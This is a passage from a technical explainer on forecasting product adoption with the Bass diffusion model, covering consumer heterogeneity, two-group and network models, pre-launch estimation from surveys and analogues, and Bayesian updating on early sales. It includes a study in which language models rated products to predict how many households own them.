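Here g is the rate at which the logarithm of the price falls (0.10 a year), s is the spread of the thresholds (0.244 on the log scale), and T is the time at which the price reaches the median threshold (6.2 years). This is the logistic curve, which is a Bass curve with p = 0 and q = g/s = 0.41.

At the launch price, 7.3% of households buy at once. By the algebra for records that start late, the remaining households follow a Bass curve with p = 0.41 × 0.073 = 0.03 and q = 0.41 × 0.927 = 0.38, the same coefficients as in the worked case. An analyst would attribute q = 0.38 to word of mouth, although the example has none. If the price fell twice as fast, both coefficients would double.

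The logistic distribution only simplifies the algebra. For any adoption curve F(t) and any steadily falling price, some distribution of thresholds reproduces the curve exactly, namely the one in which the share of households willing to pay the price at time t is F(t). Total sales alone therefore cannot distinguish contagion from differences between households.

Price changes can help to distinguish the effect of income differences from that of copying. If income differences explained the sales in the example, sales would stop if the price stopped falling in year four, unless incomes rose. If people were copying one another, sales would keep growing until the seventh year.

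Young (2007), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, is more optimistic about what can be learned from the curve alone. He shows that contagion, social influence and social learning each restrict how an adoption curve can accelerate, however people differ, and proposes using these restrictions to tell the three apart. This test can rule out a mechanism if the data violate its restriction, but it cannot rule out independent buyers responding to a price, because their thresholds can produce any shape the restrictions allow.

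### Income inequality and culture

In *Social Contagion and Income Heterogeneity in New Product Diffusion* (2004), Van den Bulte and Stremersch looked for evidence of both explanations across countries. They collected estimates of p and q from published applications of the Bass model to consumer durables and related the ratio q/p, which determines the curve's shape, to characteristics of the countries and products. They used income inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, as a proxy for heterogeneity, and the psychologist Geert Hofstede's national culture scores as a proxy for people's sensitivity to what others do.

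The ratio was higher in countries with more unequal incomes, in less individualist cultures, in cultures that accept large differences in power, and for products with competing technical standards, where buyers have reason to wait and see what others choose. These results gave some support to both explanations. Patna (2009), in *National Culture, Income, and Diffusion of New Products and Technologies*, ran the same kind of test with the cultural dimensions of GLOBE, another international survey, and found significant effects for four of them.

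A correlation across countries does not show how much of any one product's q comes from imitation. Inequality and culture are the same for every product in a country, so hundreds of estimates from a few dozen countries provide only a few dozen independent observations of either. q/p falls sharply when early sales are missing, so differences in when national records begin can look like differences in behaviour.

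Whether inequality is expected to raise or lower q/p depends on the model. In the G/SG model with α = 1, q/p is the scale of the distribution of people's reluctance to buy, so a wider spread means a higher q/p. In the falling-price example, doubling the spread of thresholds around the same median lets 22% of households buy at launch, and q/p falls from 12.7 to 3.6.

### Buyers who learn about quality

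*The Innovation Diffusion Process in a Heterogeneous Population* (Chatterjee and Eliashberg, 1990) derives the market's adoption curve from individual decisions. In the model, each person dislikes risk and starts with an uncertain opinion of how well the product performs. As information arrives, the person revises this opinion by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior belief with new evidence. The person buys when the expected benefit, less an allowance for risk, exceeds a threshold set by the price. People differ in their initial perceptions, their preferences and how strongly they respond to information.

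A simplified version with textbook formulas (normal distributions and constant risk aversion) makes the steps visible. Let v₀ be what the product is worth to a household at first, after the allowance for risk, and x the average value in the reports it hears. Let k be the number of reports that its initial opinion counts for. After n reports, the product is worth

(k·v₀ + n·x) / (k + n)

Setting this equal to the price P gives the number of reports the household needs:

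n* = k(P − v₀) / (x − P)

A household that expects $250 of benefit but deducts $50 for uncertainty has v₀ = $200. If the price is $300, reports average $400 and k = 4, it needs four reports before it will buy. A more sceptical household with v₀ = $100 needs eight. For a household with v₀ = $200 but less use for the product, reports from similar households might average only $320, and it would need twenty. If the average report x is below the price, the household never buys, however many reports it hears, so it is not part of the market potential m.

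To get from households to a market, suppose n* follows an exponential distribution with mean ν, and N(t) is the number of reports each household has heard by time t. Then F = 1 − e^(−N/ν). If outside sources supply reports at rate a and earlier buyers supply them at rate bF, differentiating gives

dF/dt = [(a + bF)/ν] × (1 − F)

This is the Bass equation with p = a/ν and q = b/ν. If households need ten reports on average, the worked case requires 0.3 reports a year from outside sources and 3.8 a year from earlier buyers once everyone has adopted. Therefore q reflects both how much buyers talk and how much persuasion others need. A price cut that halved every n* would double both p and q without any extra conversation.

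Niculescu, Shin and Whang (2012) note that Chatterjee and Eliashberg's full model can reproduce four established aggregate models, depending on how consumers differ. The model is appealing in practice because a firm can measure its individual-level quantities by survey before launch and predict who will buy early. Chatterjee and Eliashberg tried this in a pilot study, which they describe as a preliminary test. A dissertation with the same main title as their paper limits the approach to durable products that people think about carefully before buying. Guseo and Guidolin (2014), in *Heterogeneity in diffusion of innovations modelling*, observe that the model's complexity has limited its direct use.

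### Influentials and imitators

Van den Bulte and Joshi divide the eventual adopters into two groups. A share θ are influentials, who keep in touch with new developments, and the rest are imitators. Imitators respond to influentials, but influentials do not respond to imitators. The two hazards are

h₁ = p₁ + q₁F₁

h₂ = p₂ + q₂[wF₁ + (1 − w)F₂]

where F₁ and F₂ are the shares of each group that have adopted, and w is the weight that imitators give to influentials rather than to one another. The market curve is F = θF₁ + (1 − θ)F₂. With θ = 1 the model reduces to the Bass model. In the purest case, q₁ and p₂ are both zero, so influentials decide independently and imitators only imitate.

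One of Van den Bulte and Joshi's examples of the pure case has p₁ = 0.25, q₂ = 0.40, θ = 0.15 and w = 0.01. The table uses these values for a market of one million, with time in years.

| Years after launch | Adoptions per year, independents | Imitators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37,500 | 0 | 37,500 |
| 2 | 22,700 | 2,100 | 24,800 |
| 4.5 | 12,200 | 7,200 | 19,400 |
| 7 | 6,500 | 19,000 | 25,500 |
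| 9 | 4,000 | 37,100 | 41,100 |
| 14 | 1,100 | 85,800 | 86,900 |

Sales halve in four and a half years and then rise to more than twice their launch level. The independents run out before the imitators, who pay them almost no attention, get going. In this pure case, sales fall from the first day if

θp₁ > (1 − θ)q₂w

Here the left side is 0.0375 and the right side 0.0034. If imitators gave independents a weight above 0.11, sales would rise from launch.

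Three years into this example, a forecaster who fitted an exponential decline to the launch rate and the current rate would predict about 200,000 buyers in all, a fifth of the true number. But a product with only 200,000 buyers would have nearly the same sales history, so the forecaster would need evidence other than sales data to know that a second group exists.

The marketing writer Geoffrey Moore called such a dip in sales a chasm and argued that firms must change the product to cross it. In the model, sales recover even if the product stays the same. Van den Bulte and Joshi add that if mainstream buyers find the product itself unacceptable, the firm must change it.

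The last buyers need not be imitators. With p₁ = 0.15, q₂ = 0.50 and θ = w = 0.25, the sales curve looks like an ordinary Bass curve, but the independents' share of new adoptions starts rising again after 7.3 periods, when 37% of the market has yet to buy. By then imitators are adopting faster than independents, so independents make up a growing share of the remaining buyers.

This also gives another reason for estimates to drift as data accumulate. When imitators weight everyone equally (w = θ), the pure model has the form of a Bass equation whose coefficients change over time:

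p(t) = p₁π(t), q(t) = q₂[1 − π(t)]

where π(t) is the share of independents among people who have not yet bought. In the example, p(t) starts at 0.0375, dips briefly and eventually rises to 0.15, while q(t) falls from 0.375 towards zero after a brief rise. A forecaster who fits constant coefficients will see p rise and q fall, the pattern that Van den Bulte and Lilien found.

### How well the two-group model fits

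Van den Bulte and Joshi's comparison using the Bayesian information criterion covered 33 series, including the CDs and the eight others mentioned earlier. Positive numbers in the table favour the two-group model, and a difference of 3 points counts as evidence of a better fit. The last column refers to Karmeshu and Goswami's model, in which p and q vary smoothly across the population.

| Data | Series | Against Bass | Against G/SG | Against Karmeshu–Goswami |
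|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetracycline | 1 | 10.4 | 13.3 | 9.0 |
| Music CDs | 19 | 58.8 | 44.1 | 1.2 |
| High-tech products | 5 | 9.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Other innovations | 8 | 0.7 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The two-group model does clearly better where there was reason beforehand to expect two groups, but some of its advantage depends on how the analyst treats the errors. If one period's error can carry over into the next, the model's lead on CDs falls to 34 points over Bass and 23 over G/SG. If errors are proportional to sales, G/SG beats it on the high-tech products by 7 points. The two-group model nearly ties with Karmeshu and Goswami's model, which means that analysts can rarely tell, even from long sales records, whether a market has two distinct groups or a continuous range of consumers.

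The tetracycline series is the only one that researchers can check against data on individuals. It covers 125 doctors in the American Midwest who could start prescribing the antibiotic in the mid-1950s, 109 of whom had done so after 17 months. The Bass model estimated the market at 111 or 112 doctors, only two or three more than had already adopted, while the two-group model estimated 127 to 131. The two-group model classed 81% of the doctors as independents and implied that only independents were left to adopt after month 11. That agrees with the original study by Coleman, Katz and Menzel, who asked the doctors about their professional contacts and found that those who adopted last were poorly connected to their colleagues.

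Even this case is disputed. In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) added data on the drug companies' advertising, and the evidence of contagion among the doctors disappeared. Doctors who seemed to be following one another may have been responding to the same advertisements.

### People who see only their neighbours

The Bass equation assumes that everyone is in contact with everyone else. In the version for individuals given by Langrené and colleagues, a person who has not yet bought does so at rate p, plus q/m for each earlier adopter. According to *Monotone convergence of spreading processes on networks* (2024), Niu derived the ordinary Bass equation as the limit of this random process as the population grows to infinity, and Fibich and Gibori solved the opposite extreme, in which people form a circle and each is in contact only with the neighbours on either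 side.

The circle is simple enough to work out. Let S_k be the chance that k people in a row have all not adopted. The row is broken when one of them adopts independently, at rate kp, or when adopters just outside influence the people at its ends, at a total rate of q if both outside neighbours have bought. This gives

dS_k/dt = −(kp + q)S_k + qS_(k+1)

Substituting S_k = e^(−(k−1)pt)·S₁ solves the whole set of equations at once. The hazard is p + q(1 − e^(−pt)), compared with p + qF(t) in the Bass model, and

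F(t) = 1 − e^(−(p+q)t + (q/p)(1 − e^(−pt)))

With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 in both markets, the circle falls behind slowly at first and then by a wide margin.

| | Everyone connected (Bass) | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted after 1 year | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| After 3 years | 15% | 13% |
| After 6.2 years | 46% | 32% |
| After 12.4 years | 92% | 68% |
| Peak, years after launch | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Peak adoptions per year, m = 1 million | 110,600 | 63,900 |

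People who have not bought tend to be near others who have not bought, so imitation affects them late. New adoptions peak at almost the same time, but the peak is 42% lower and the curve has a long right tail. After three years the two markets differ by about two percentage points, too little for a forecaster to tell them apart.

Real social networks lie between these extremes, and recent mathematical work covers some of the intermediate cases. In *Explicit solutions of the Bass and SI models on hypernetworks* (2024), influence comes from groups of three instead of pairs, and the only qualitative change is that the adoption rate can fall at first. This happens because two adopters must act together to persuade a third person, so at launch there is almost no imitation to offset the shrinking number of people left to buy independently. *Diffusion of new products with heterogeneous consumers*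 (2021) shows that when not everyone is connected to everyone else, the effect of differences between consumers depends on where those consumers are in the network. *Optimal promotions of new products on networks* (2025) notes that earlier studies of the best timing for promotions all assumed a fully connected market, and derives exact equations for some structured networks.

### Why a close fit to simulated data proves little

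For most realistic networks there is no formula, so researchers use agent-based models, which are computer simulations in which each consumer follows a decision rule. In *Exploring associations between micro-level models of innovation diffusion and emerging macro-level adoption*, 40,000 consumers occupy a 200-by-200 grid. The program makes 1,000 of them adopt during the first one to eight steps. Everyone else gives equal weight to the product's advantage and the share of their contacts who have it, and adopts once the total favours buying. A consumer with eight contacts adopts once two of them have the product, or just one if the product has the larger of the two advantages tested.

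The 360 runs varied the advantage, speed of introduction, starting positions, number of contacts and network structure. The Bass fits of over 98% mentioned earlier came from these runs, although the simulated consumers do not follow the Bass equation. They have thresholds instead of a chance of buying that rises with F, and nobody outside the initial 1,000 adopts independently.

The high figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because it refers to cumulative adoption, and almost any smooth S-curve fits a running total well. When Van den Bulte and Joshi fitted cumulative totals, their lowest R² was 0.992, and they dismissed the statistic as uninformative.

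Replacing up to 4% of the links between neighbours with links to distant people raised the estimate of q from 0.35 to about 0.70, although no consumer became easier to influence. It also slightly lowered the estimate of p, which should reflect only outside influence, even though that influence had not changed. Two countries with different values of q may therefore differ in who knows whom rather than in how readily people imitate.

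According to Guseo and Guidolin, Rahmandad and Sterman compared two versions of an epidemic model, one that simulated individuals and one that used differential equations. The structure of the network strongly affected the results, and differences between individuals had less effect.

### What the extra detail buys a forecaster

Extra detail seldom improves forecasts early in a product's life. The full two-group model has seven parameters, including market size, while the Bass model has three. Van den Bulte and Joshi compared how well the models fitted past sales, but not how well they forecast. In 27 of their 33 series, the estimate of w was at or very near 0 or 1, which suggests that sales totals contain little information about whom imitators copy. Guseo and Guidolin describe the history of pre-recorded cassettes in Italy with a mixture of four Bass curves that share one ratio q/p but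 run at different speeds. That model has nine parameters, which is reasonable for a completed history but far too many for a product in its fifth year.

Modelling two groups of consumers separately helps with products that have a known group of enthusiasts, such as music, games, films and some medical and high-tech products. A forecaster can treat the early burst of sales as the enthusiasts' purchases and set the size of the second group from a survey or from similar products. According to the online journal Knowledge at Wharton, Van den Bulte and Joshi have a spreadsheet that approximates their equations, and standard statistics software can estimate the model.

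Data on individual households are more informative than any refinement of the curve. Heiman, McWilliams and Zilberman (2022), in *Adoption of Innovations*, point out that threshold models let researchers use such data to measure how wealth, education and attitudes to risk affect when households adopt. Without household data, it is safer to treat q as a description of how fast sales accelerate than to base a referral campaign's budget on it.

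Van den Bulte and Joshi suggest that firms that launch many products a year, such as record labels, publishers and film studios, estimate θ, w and q₂ for each past release and relate the estimates to the release's characteristics. This would give them a starting point for forecasting the next release before it has any sales.

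## Forecasting before launch and updating on the first sales

Before a product goes on sale, there are no sales data to fit, so forecasters must estimate p, q and m from other sources. They usually estimate the market potential, m, from a count of possible buyers and a survey of their intentions. They base p and q on comparable products already on the market, called analogues. After launch, they can use the product's own sales to correct these estimates.

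Many firms rely on managers' judgment instead of the model. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, advise against using judgment alone. People extrapolate even straight lines poorly and exponential growth worse, so they are unlikely to draw a good S-curve for a product with no sales history. Goodwin and colleagues recommend basing the forecast on a diffusion model and using judgment and surveys to supply its inputs.

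### Market potential from a survey

The forecaster first has to decide who could ever use the product. Albers (2004), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch*, recalls that when mobile phones were new, T-Mobile thought only busy business travellers would need one. Millions of teenagers later bought them. Even a careful survey of business travellers would have missed these buyers.

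A survey of the right group then shows how many people intend to buy, but many who say they will buy never do. Suppose 12.5 million households could use a product. In a survey, 4% choose the highest level on a scale of likelihood and 12% choose the second highest. Counting both groups in full gives 2 million buyers. Goodwin and colleagues describe a correction that weights each level by the share of people at that level who went on to buy similar products in the past. With the weights they quote, 0.96 for the highest level and 0.36 for the second, and zero for everyone else, the estimate is half as large:

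12.5 million × (0.96 × 4% + 0.36 × 12%) = 1.02 million

If the survey question covers only the next two years, the answers estimate mF(2), not m. In the worked case F(2) is 8.5%, so the eventual market is about twelve times the number of people who buy within two years.

A survey that asks about both first-year and eventual purchases also gives an estimate of p, because the share of eventual adopters who buy in the first year is close to p(1 + q/2). If that share is 3.6% and q is 0.38, p is about 0.036/1.19, or 0.03. It is hard to estimate q from a survey, because respondents would have to predict how other people's purchases will affect them.

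In 2010, Van Ittersum and Feinberg asked students at one university how likely they were to have bought a phone with satellite navigation by each of several dates over the next two years. According to Goodwin and colleagues, the resulting forecasts were highly accurate, but the test used only eight data points, which were not independent of one another.

Some errors remain however the survey is worded. People overstate their interest in products that reflect well on them, such as exercise machines, and understate their interest in cars that burn a lot of fuel. Answering the survey can make people more likely to buy. Respondents find it hard to judge something they have never seen, so the answers are least reliable for the newest kinds of product. Goodwin and colleagues report that answers are more reliable when the survey names a specific brand and asks people to compare versions.

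Managers who estimate m themselves have a reason to overestimate it, because their project competes with others for money. A forecaster can average their figure with the survey's, as Robert Thomas proposed in 1987, but if both are too high, the average will also be too high.

### Which average to use for p and q

The usual starting values, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year, are averages from *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), which pools the results of 213 applications from 15 articles. It relates the estimates to product type, country, model form and estimation method, so a forecaster can adjust the averages to suit a particular launch.

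Other collections of products give very different averages. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) fitted the model to 32 American consumer durables and compared the average coefficients with earlier ones. The table adds the medians of the 32 estimates and the peak that each pair of coefficients implies.

| Source of the coefficients | p | q | Peak, years after launch |
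|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 213 applications | 0.03 | 0.38 | 6.2 |
| Mean of Bass's 11 durables | 0.0167 | 0.33 | 8.6 |
| Mean of 32 durables | 0.0076 | 0.276 | 12.7 |
| Median of 32 durables | 0.0015 | 0.277 | 18.7 |

A few products with a very high p pull up the mean. Among the 32 durables, the electric knife and the trash compactor account for 59% of the sum of the p values. The median is a fifth of the mean. With the median p, the model predicts a peak at 18.7 years, close to the products' actual average of 19.6. The match is partly luck, because some of the sales records begin years after launch. But the median is still a safer summary than the mean, because p ranges from 0.00002 for dishwashers to 0.097 for electric knives.

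Averaging the coefficients of two analogues can give a curve unlike either. In Kohli and colleagues' estimates, colour television has p = 0.00011 and q = 0.640, which put its peak 13.6 years after launch. Video games have p = 0.0198 and q = 0.307, with a peak at 8.4 years. Averaging the coefficients gives p = 0.00995 and q = 0.473, with a peak at 8.0 years, earlier than either product's.

Albers attributes the risk to the dependence between estimates of p, q and m, which means that values averaged separately may be inconsistent with one another. He proposes averaging visible features of the sales curves instead: the date of the peak, sales in the peak period as a share of all sales up to then, and the level of peak sales. The first two determine p and q, which a spreadsheet's solver can find. For the two products above, the average time to peak is 11.0 years.

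Albers then sets m at twice the sales in the peak period, which must be a mistake for twice the cumulative sales up to the peak. In the worked example, the true market is one million buyers. The printed formula gives 221,000, and the corrected one gives about 920,000.

### Satellite television

DIRECTV, an American satellite television company, commissioned the best-known pre-launch forecast with the Bass model. In 1992, two years before the service began, Frank Bass and three co-authors forecast subscriptions over its first five years. They set the parameters partly from potential customers' stated intentions and partly by analogy, as they describe in *DIRECTV* (2001).

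According to Goodwin and colleagues, managers judged whether subscriptions would grow more like colour television sales in the 1960s or cable subscriptions in the 1980s. If they chose colour television, they would still have had to choose which sales data to use. Marković and Jukić's series starts in 1963 and gives p = 0.0185 and q = 0.616, which implies that 40% of eventual adopters have bought after five years. Kohli and colleagues' series starts in 1954, and their curve implies that only 0.4% have bought after five years. Two analysts who agreed on the analogue and the market size could therefore produce five-year forecasts that differ a hundredfold.

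A forecaster would use the 1963 curve for a service that is about to take off and the 1954 curve for one that will remain a novelty for years. This choice requires a judgment about the new product and can't be made from the analogue's sales alone.

Bass and his co-authors judged their forecast "quite good" against actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999. Schaeffler (2000), in the trade press, put the number of subscribers at about 12 million on 1 January 2000, or 12% of American households with a television. DirecTV had 70% of these subscribers and EchoStar had the rest. Time's *Cable Gets Dished*, written soon after the launch, quoted media analysts who expected 8 to 10 million customers by 2000. The actual number was at least a fifth higher.

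The comparison with actual subscriptions covers only the rising part of the curve. Next TV's *DBS Eyes Record Sales in 2000* reports that DirecTV and EchoStar together added 2.69 million new customers in the first eleven months of 1999, 54% more than a year earlier. With average coefficients of 0.03 and 0.38, the Bass model would have predicted growth of only 10% to 15% by then. Sales that are still accelerating provide very little information about m, the size of the market, so the forecast's success shows only that Bass and his co-authors got early growth about right.

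The subscriber count also includes people who already had satellite television. In 1999 DirecTV took over PrimeStar, an older satellite service, and was moving its customers to the new system, 77,000 of them in November alone.

In 1980, the United States Department of Energy used the Bass model to forecast the adoption of solar batteries before their launch. According to the University of Notre Dame's *The Bass Model In Action*, the department surveyed home builders to choose initial values for p and q. It concluded that the technology was not yet good enough for satisfied owners to recommend it, and postponed its plans for a wide introduction, so there were no sales to test the forecast against. This is a common problem in judging pre-launch forecasts, because pessimistic ones tend to stop the launch.

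### Choosing the analogues

Thomas listed 25 factors for judging how similar two products are, including the buyers' behaviour, the marketing plan and the nature of the innovation. Goodwin and colleagues find many of them vague. In a 2013 study of consumer electronics, they scored similarity on 13 factors that were more concrete, including whether the product was portable, whether a small business could use it, and how many days an average consumer would have to work to pay for it. They then forecast each new product using a Bass model with the average coefficients of its analogues.

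Analogues chosen for similarity did only slightly better than analogues picked at random, and the evidence for that difference was weak. The number of analogues mattered more. Forecasts improved as it rose from one to 23, but most of the gain came from the first five. A single analogue may have had a shortage, a price war or a famous advertisement that the new product will not have, and averaging over several products reduces the effect of such events.

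Managers who choose by intuition also tend to pick products that are recent or easy to remember, or that resemble the new one only on the surface. They often still prefer the first candidate they thought of after a better one turns up.

The age of an analogue also matters. Goodwin and colleagues found signs that q has been rising over time for consumer electronics, so forecasts based on old products may underestimate the speed of diffusion. But recent products have short sales records, which tend to make estimates of p too low and estimates of q too high. Correcting older analogues for the rise in q might solve this, though Goodwin and colleagues know of no research that has tried it.

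A firm that has already launched the same product in another country can borrow p, q and the ceiling from there, after adjusting them for differences between the countries. Goodwin and colleagues cite work linking p and q to how mobile and cosmopolitan a population is, the role of women and the reach of mass media. They also cite a finding that developing countries take longer to reach peak sales and end with a lower share of adopters.

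The adjustments are hard to estimate. Albers reports a 1996 study by Ihde that pooled data on the spread of mobile phones in 17 European countries. Ihde expected several national traits to matter, but car ownership, urbanization, trade and the spread of information services had no statistically significant effect. Lower prices clearly enlarged the market, and the share of women in employment had a borderline positive effect. With only 17 countries, even a sizeable effect can be hard to detect.

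### The missing failures

Nearly all published estimates of p, q and m come from products that succeeded. Products that fail quickly leave too few sales data to fit the model, and statistical agencies seldom begin to track them. Kohli and colleagues limited their sample to successes, partly because data on failures are hard to find. Forecasts that use average coefficients from such a sample therefore estimate how fast a product will spread if it succeeds.

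This selection distorts the estimate of market potential most, because every analogue in the sample found a market. In their technical note, Lilien and colleagues recommend building the probability of failure into the forecast, but add that researchers know little about how sales of failed products develop.

A forecast is more useful when it keeps success and failure separate instead of averaging them. Suppose a product has a 60% chance of reaching a million buyers and a 40% chance of failing almost at once. The expected number of buyers is 600,000, but a factory built for that number would be too small if the product succeeded and nearly useless if it failed. The manager needs the adoption curve for a success, the probability of success, and a cheap way to find out early whether the product is succeeding.

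### Years since the invention

Kohli and colleagues looked for a predictor that a firm can know before sales begin. They defined incubation time as the number of years between the last patent on a product before its launch and the year when substantial sales began. It averaged 8.3 years across their 32 durables, ranging from zero for electric knives to 23 years for dishwashers, which were patented in 1889. Factors that delay a launch, such as a high price, missing complementary products or the need to change household habits, are likely to slow sales afterward too.

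Products with longer incubation tended to take longer to reach their sales peak (a correlation of 0.68) and to have a lower p. Incubation length had no reliable relation to q.

Dishwashers have an unusual influence on the result, since their sales took 49 years to peak. Without them, the correlation in Kohli and colleagues' data falls to 0.54, and a straight line through the other 27 products that had peaked gives

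years from launch to peak = 12.3 + 0.9 × incubation time

This line is typically off by about seven years. That is accurate enough to distinguish a product that will peak within a decade from one that will take thirty years, but not to decide when to build a factory.

Incubation time also has a practical drawback. It ends when substantial sales begin, so a firm launching a product knows how many years have passed since the patent but not how long the full incubation time will be.

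### Predicting from a product's attributes

A forecaster can also relate the outcomes of many products to their attributes and apply the relation to the new one, instead of choosing a few analogues. Albers describes an early attempt by Bähr-Sepplfricke (1999), who studied 20 consumer durables and telecommunication services. She made p and q depend on attributes such as whether the product saves time, costs money to run or makes a good gift. Her model explained 85% of the variation in the data but did not predict well in cross-validation, which tests forecasts for products left out of the estimation. It had 15 coefficients, 12 of them for the effects of six attributes on both p and q, which is a lot to estimate from 20 products.

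To forecast adoption before launch, Lee and co-authors (2014) fitted the Bass model to a set of existing products, then regressed the estimated parameters on experts' ratings of each product and its market. The regression then gives estimates of p, q and m for a new product from its ratings. Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, point out that the products came from a single category, which limits how far the relation generalizes.

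Vartanova and colleagues predict something simpler, the share of people whose household owns a technology at a given date. In 2022 they asked 678 American adults which of 65 products launched over the previous two decades they or anyone in their household owned. Respondents also rated the products they knew on how useful, enjoyable and easy to use people in general would find them, and on how much others would encourage their use.

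A regression then predicted ownership from these four ratings and the product's age. Vartanova and colleagues repeated this estimation 65 times, leaving out a different technology each time and predicting its ownership. They also had two language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, rate the same products. The table gives the average error in percentage points, first for the level of ownership and then for its change between 2022 and a second survey in 2025. The predictions of change also used each product's ownership in 2022.

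| Information used | Error in the level | Error in the change |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other technologies | 15.1 | 3.02 |
| Age of the technology | 14.4 | 2.56 |
| Age and human ratings | 12.0 | 2.55 |
| Age and GPT-5.5's ratings | 7.5 | 2.61 |
| Age and Claude Opus 4.7's ratings | 7.1 | 2.59 |

Human ratings reduce the error in the level by 17%, and the best language model's ratings halve it. The models may do better partly because their ratings date from 2026, when it was common knowledge which of the 65 products had caught on. Their ratings of social influence hardly correlate with people's, and Vartanova and colleagues suspect that these ratings reflect how widely a product is used, which is close to the outcome itself.

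To test for this, Vartanova and colleagues compared ratings from earlier and later releases of each model for 16 newer products whose outcomes could have been only in the later release's training data. The later releases did not systematically rate successes higher and failures lower than the earlier ones did. This is reassuring, but the same test is impossible for the 65 products behind the main result, because the training data for both releases included their outcomes.

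The ratings did not help predict changes in ownership. Assuming that ownership stays the same gives an average error of 3.23 points. A model that uses only a product's age and its ownership in 2022 reduces the error to 2.56 points, and adding any set of ratings leaves it about the same. None of the models that use ratings beat the no-change forecast by a clear margin. Ownership of most of the 65 products barely changed in three years, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

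A predicted level of ownership gives only one equation for the three unknowns in a Bass forecast, p, q and m. If the method predicts that 5% of households will own a product five years after launch, and the forecaster assumes p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, then F(5) is 33% and the market potential m is 15% of households. Dividing by 33% also triples any error in the predicted level. The average error of 7 points would become 21 points in m, although errors tend to be smaller for products that few people own.

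The 65 products include many that few people bought, which is an advantage over collections of past successes. Vartanova and colleagues have also published 2027 predictions for eleven products launched in 2025 and 2026, which will test the method on products whose outcomes could not have been in the models' training data. Using Claude's ratings, they predict that 1.0% of their respondents will own the 1X Neo home robot, and using GPT-5.5's ratings, they predict 0.4%.

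### Combining the prior with early sales

When the first sales figures arrive, the forecaster has two estimates of the market size m, one from before launch and one from the sales. Bayes' rule weights each in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. Combining the logarithms of the estimates works best, because m cannot be negative and errors in it are usually proportional, meaning that an estimate is as likely to be twice the true value as half of it.

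Suppose the pre-launch estimate of m is 1.0 million, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale. That means roughly a two-thirds chance that the truth lies between 0.74 and 1.35 million. After a few years, a fit to the sales gives 1.6 million with a standard deviation of 0.6, a large uncertainty because early sales reveal little about m. The update takes three steps:

1. The precisions are 1/0.3² = 11.1 for the prior and 1/0.6² = 2.8 for the sales estimate. The sales estimate therefore gets a weight of 2.8/13.9, or 20%.
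2. The new estimate of ln m, in millions, is 0.8 × ln 1.0 + 0.2 × ln 1.6 = 0.094, so m is 1.10 million.
3. The new standard deviation is 1/√13.9 = 0.27.

In the worked case, with the launch rate pm and the growth rate q − p held fixed, raising m from 1.0 to 1.1 million increases the forecast peak from 110,600 to 119,200 adoptions a year. The sales estimate alone would have given a peak of 162,900. The uncertainty has fallen only from 0.30 to 0.27, and the forecaster should expect another year or two of sales to change the estimate again.

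A year later, the forecaster will refit the model to the whole sales series, including the sales already used. The forecaster should combine the new estimate with the original prior of 1.0 million. Combining it with the updated forecast of 1.10 million would count the early sales twice.

Kohli and colleagues' test gives some idea of how much this helps. They fitted the Bass model to the first four, six and eight years of sales of their 32 durables, forecast the share of adopters one to three years ahead, and compared the results with forecasts from priors alone and from combinations of the two.

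| Forecast uses | Average error |
|---|---|
| Sales only | 34.3% |
| Prior from product category and launch year | 37.8% |
| The same prior and sales | 33.1% |
| Prior that also uses incubation time | 31.5% |
| The same prior and sales | 26.1% |

When combined with sales, the ordinary prior reduced the error by only about one percentage point, while the prior with incubation time reduced it by eight. Even without the product's own sales, the prior with incubation time did slightly better than the sales fits. But Kohli and colleagues do not say that they left each product out of the regressions that set its prior. If they included it, the reported gain from incubation time is too large.

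### Learning the prior from many products

In the example, the forecaster chose the prior's standard deviation of 0.3. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates it from a collection of products. It assumes that each product's sales scatter around its own Bass curve and that the parameters of these curves come from a common distribution, whose mean and spread the model estimates at the same time. If τ is the spread of ln m between products and s the error of the estimate from a new product's own sales, the weight on those sales is

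τ²/(τ² + s²)

With τ = 0.3 and s = 0.6, the weight is 20%, as in the example. In a more varied collection with τ = 1.0, the weight rises to 74%, so the other products contribute much less, and the estimate of m rises to 1.41 million. This is why Lenk and Rao, who introduced the method to new-product forecasting in 1990, got better forecasts from fairly similar products. The method also gives less weight to past products whose own parameters are uncertain, whereas an ordinary regression on their estimated coefficients weights them all equally.

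Lee, Boatwright and Kamakura (2003) used a Bayesian approach to predict the sales of some music albums from the characteristics of others. Goodwin and colleagues object that the analogue albums were on sale at the same time as the albums being forecast, so the predictions used information that a label would not have had before a release.

A prior can also come from a computer simulation of consumers in a social network. The forecaster simulates many launches under plausible assumptions, fits the Bass model to each and uses the resulting distribution of p and q as the prior. This prior depends heavily on the assumed network. In the simulation with 40,000 consumers described earlier, rewiring up to 4% of the links doubled the estimate of q. Goodwin and colleagues also note that nobody has settled how to calibrate such models without adoption data, which a firm lacks before launch. The method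 seems most useful when a firm has launched earlier products to the same group of people and can check the simulated curves against those products' sales.

### Updating every period

Engineers developed the Kalman filter to track moving objects from noisy measurements, and Xie and co-authors applied it to diffusion models in 1997. Each period, the filter forecasts the next sales figure from the current parameters, compares the forecast with the actual figure, and changes the parameters by a share of the difference. The share depends on how much of the difference could be due to wrong parameters and how much to noise in the sales.

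Take the hypothetical product from the discussion of early sales with m = 1 million, p = 0.01 and q = 0.40. Its forecast for the fourth year is 36,300 adoptions, and a market 10% larger would raise that by only about 300. Suppose the launch rate and early growth are known and the prior for m again has a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale. The uncertainty about m then adds about 900 adoptions to the standard deviation of the forecast. If ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 4% of sales, or 1,450, the share of a surprise due to m is

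900²/(900² + 1,450²) = 28%

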